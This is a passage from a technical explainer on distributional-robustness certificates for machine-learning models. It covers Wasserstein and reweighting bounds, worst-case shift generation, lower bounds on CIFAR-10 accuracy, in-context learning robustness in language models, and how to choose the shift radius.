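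Chu tested the certificate on a network with two inputs and two layers of 16 tanh units, which predicts the travel time to the centre of Madrid from 1,000 places in the city. For radii up to 0.001, the concave certificate was clearly tighter than the Lipschitz bound. Chu also computed a common estimate that multiplies ρ by the average slope of the loss, which can be too high or too low. For instance, the two-input relu network of the previous section has zero slope at (−0.5, 0), although its output rises to 2 elsewhere. A second experiment, on MNIST, measured the gap between training and test accuracy for networks of different sizes, so it does not show how tight the certificate is for image classifiers.

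### Making the inner problem concave

In 2018 Sinha and co-authors proposed solving the inner maximisation by choosing a large λ. Suppose the cost is the squared distance and the loss is smooth, with an upward curvature of at most s in every direction. The penalty λ·cost has a curvature of 2λ, so if λ is above s/2, subtracting the penalty makes the expression strongly concave in x′. It then has a single peak, which gradient ascent will find.

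Unlike the attacks in the previous section, this search can also produce a certificate. If the search stops at a point where the slope is g, strong concavity guarantees that the supremum is at most g²/(2(2λ − s)) above the value at that point, so adding this amount to the value gives a sound upper bound.

However, ReLU networks are not smooth, and a proved limit on the curvature of a deep network can be very large. A large λ also makes the bound weak except for small shifts. If s is 1,000, λ must be above 500. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound is useless once ρ reaches 0.002, which corresponds to a typical move of about 0.045.

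Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, point to the same restriction to small shifts and add that the method has to solve a new problem for every new input. They instead train a neural network T that moves each input x to T(x), while a second network learns to predict well on the moved inputs. T can then also move inputs it was not trained on. They tried the method on simulated data, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

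Their theorems allow any λ, subject to conditions on the loss, and guarantee that the underlying training scheme gets close to a stationary point. They treat the two orders of play separately because the solutions may differ without convexity. When λ is small, the stationary point may be only a local solution and Nature may have a much better reply elsewhere, so the method gives no upper bound on the worst-case risk.

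The inputs moved by the trained network form a distribution whose distance from P is at most the average transport cost of the moves. The average loss on these inputs is therefore a valid lower bound on the worst-case risk for a radius equal to that cost. This makes generated distributions useful for finding failures in stress tests, though a good result may mean only that T missed the worst shift.

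### How low accuracy can fall under a nearby distribution

Le and colleagues looked for lower bounds on the worst-case error under 0-1 loss. Their method first searches for the misclassified input nearest to each test image. It then solves a linear programme to decide which images to move, as Nature did when it used its budget to move the cases at a distance of 0.1.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 network that labels 84.6% of unaltered images correctly. All three rows use the same numerical limit, 8 on a colour scale of 0 to 255, but apply it in different ways.

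| What the limit applies to | Lowest accuracy found | Worst-case error is at least |
|---|---|---|
| The change to every image | 55.5% | 44.5% |
| The root-mean-square change over all images | 25.2% | 74.8% |
| The average change over all images | 12.9% | 87.1% |

The first row is the adversarial-examples game. In the other rows, Nature can change already misclassified images less and the rest more, which makes it far more powerful. For this network and radius, any sound certificate for the average change must be at least 87.1% on the test images, however good the verifier.

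The second stage matters as much as the search. For the root-mean-square limit, an earlier attack reduced accuracy only to 46.7%. When Le and colleagues added refined attack points and used the linear programme to allocate the budget, the same attack reduced accuracy to 31.4%. A tester who relied on the original attack would have underestimated the worst-case error by at least 21 percentage points.

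Le and colleagues also showed that the choice of loss can put classifiers in the wrong order. Suppose there are two labels and inputs cannot move. One classifier always gives the right label a probability of 0.501, so it never errs, and its average cross-entropy is 0.691. Another gives the right label a probability of 0.499 in 90% of cases and almost 1 in the rest. It errs 90% of the time, but its average cross-entropy is only 0.626. They proved that similar reversals can occur at every radius. Every error has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, or 0.693, so dividing a certified bound on the worst-case cross-entropy by 0.693 still gives a bound on the worst-case error. However, comparing the cross-entropy of two classifiers does not reliably show which is more robust.

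### Language models that learn from examples in the prompt

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, studied how this ability holds up when the distribution of tasks shifts. Their theory covers a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in language models, on linear regression tasks with d coefficients. If Nature may shift the distribution of the coefficients by a Wasserstein distance of up to ρ, their upper bound on the worst-case risk is the ordinary risk plus

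C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a remainder of order 1/N,

where m is the size of each attention head and N is the number of examples in the prompt. For a fixed increase in risk, the largest tolerable shift should then grow with the square root of m.

This has the form of an upper bound, but it gives no numerical value for any particular model because Zhang and colleagues did not evaluate the remainder or a constant in C₁. It predicts only how the tolerable shift scales with m. In their simulations, with m between 4 and 1,024, the tolerable shift grew roughly as m to the power 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5.

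They also tested 21 pretrained language models with up to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. They gave each model examples with some of the labels flipped and recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which it stayed above 70% accuracy. With eight examples, this share rose from 0.44 for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to 0.59 for one with 3 billion. But with four examples, the 7-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than the 3-billion one.

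Zhang and colleagues present this as a qualitative test, because flipping labels is not the shift their theorem covers. A model that ignored the examples and relied on what it already knew would also tolerate any number of flipped labels. They found signs of this on a sentiment task, where the smallest Qwen model was much less sensitive to flipped labels than on a safety task. Some of the reported shares are above one half, although the experiment is described as flipping at most half of the labels. The results offer limited support for the claim that larger models are more robust and do not certify any of the 21 models.

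### Choosing c and ρ

Both kinds of certificate assume that the deployment distribution belongs to the chosen set. For reweighting, the design of the test can provide much of the evidence for this. Suppose a developer divides requests into 50 categories and gives each the same probability in testing. In any other mix of these categories, each is at most 50 times as common as it was in testing, so c = 50 covers every mix. The developer must still assume that the distribution of requests within each category stays the same.

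Without such a structure, no amount of data can prove a limit on c. A kind of input might have probability 10⁻⁹ in testing and 10⁻⁵ in deployment, a ratio of 10,000, and a thousand samples from each distribution would almost certainly contain no example of it. Inputs this rare can add at most 10⁻⁵ to the error, which is another reason to allow for a small share of uncovered cases.

The radius ρ often has to cover both the gap between the sample and P and the gap between P and the deployment distribution. The first gap is very hard to cover in high dimensions because, as Chu notes, the radius needed shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/n) for N examples with n input variables. With 12,288 variables, the width of GPT-3, and a billion examples, this factor is 0.998. For CIFAR-10 photographs, halving the radius would take 2³⁰⁷² times as many images.

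A developer who has fixed the predictor and kept fresh test data can avoid this problem. For any λ chosen in advance, the supremum in the Wasserstein formula is a fixed function of the test case, and under 0-1 loss it lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds its true average by its test average plus a margin that does not depend on the number of input variables. With 10,000 test cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.012. If the earlier example had used 10,000 fresh test cases, the bound at λ = 10 would rise from 0.060 to 0.072, and ρ would only have to cover the real shift.

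That shift is harder to justify. Gokavarapu and colleagues allow ρ to be set by the design requirements or by a confidence bound based on data. A design requirement makes sense when the source of the shift is known, as with a sensor whose average error has a guaranteed limit. Differences between past years can suggest a plausible value, but next year's shift could be larger. If the developer knows the centre of the set only to within a distance δ, the radius has to grow to ρ + δ.

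The cost function also affects which changes fall within a given radius. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can change thousands of colour values without altering its content, while a much smaller pattern of changes can fool a classifier. A radius large enough to include the shift may therefore also include attacks that would never occur by accident.

Guarding against every distribution near the old one is sometimes the wrong approach. In *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026) list several reasons why deployment may differ from historical data, including a new region or season, new information about the case at hand, and people changing their behaviour in response to each other, and argue that each calls for a different distribution. For example, a shop that loses three times as much on each missing item as on each unsold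 one should stock the 75th percentile of demand. If demand is about to rise by 20 units a day, the shop should order 20 more, which is cheaper than guarding against every distribution within the same distance of last year's.

A developer can also report the largest shift for which the bound still meets a target. With a tested error of at most 0.1% and a target of 1%, the bound meets the target for any reweighting up to c = 10. Users who know the deployment conditions can then judge whether a larger shift is plausible. Labelled cases from the deployment provide a more direct check. If the classifier gets all 300 of 300 randomly chosen cases right, its error there is at most about 1% with 95% confidence. This result requires no assumption about c or ρ, but it applies only while the deployment distribution stays the same.
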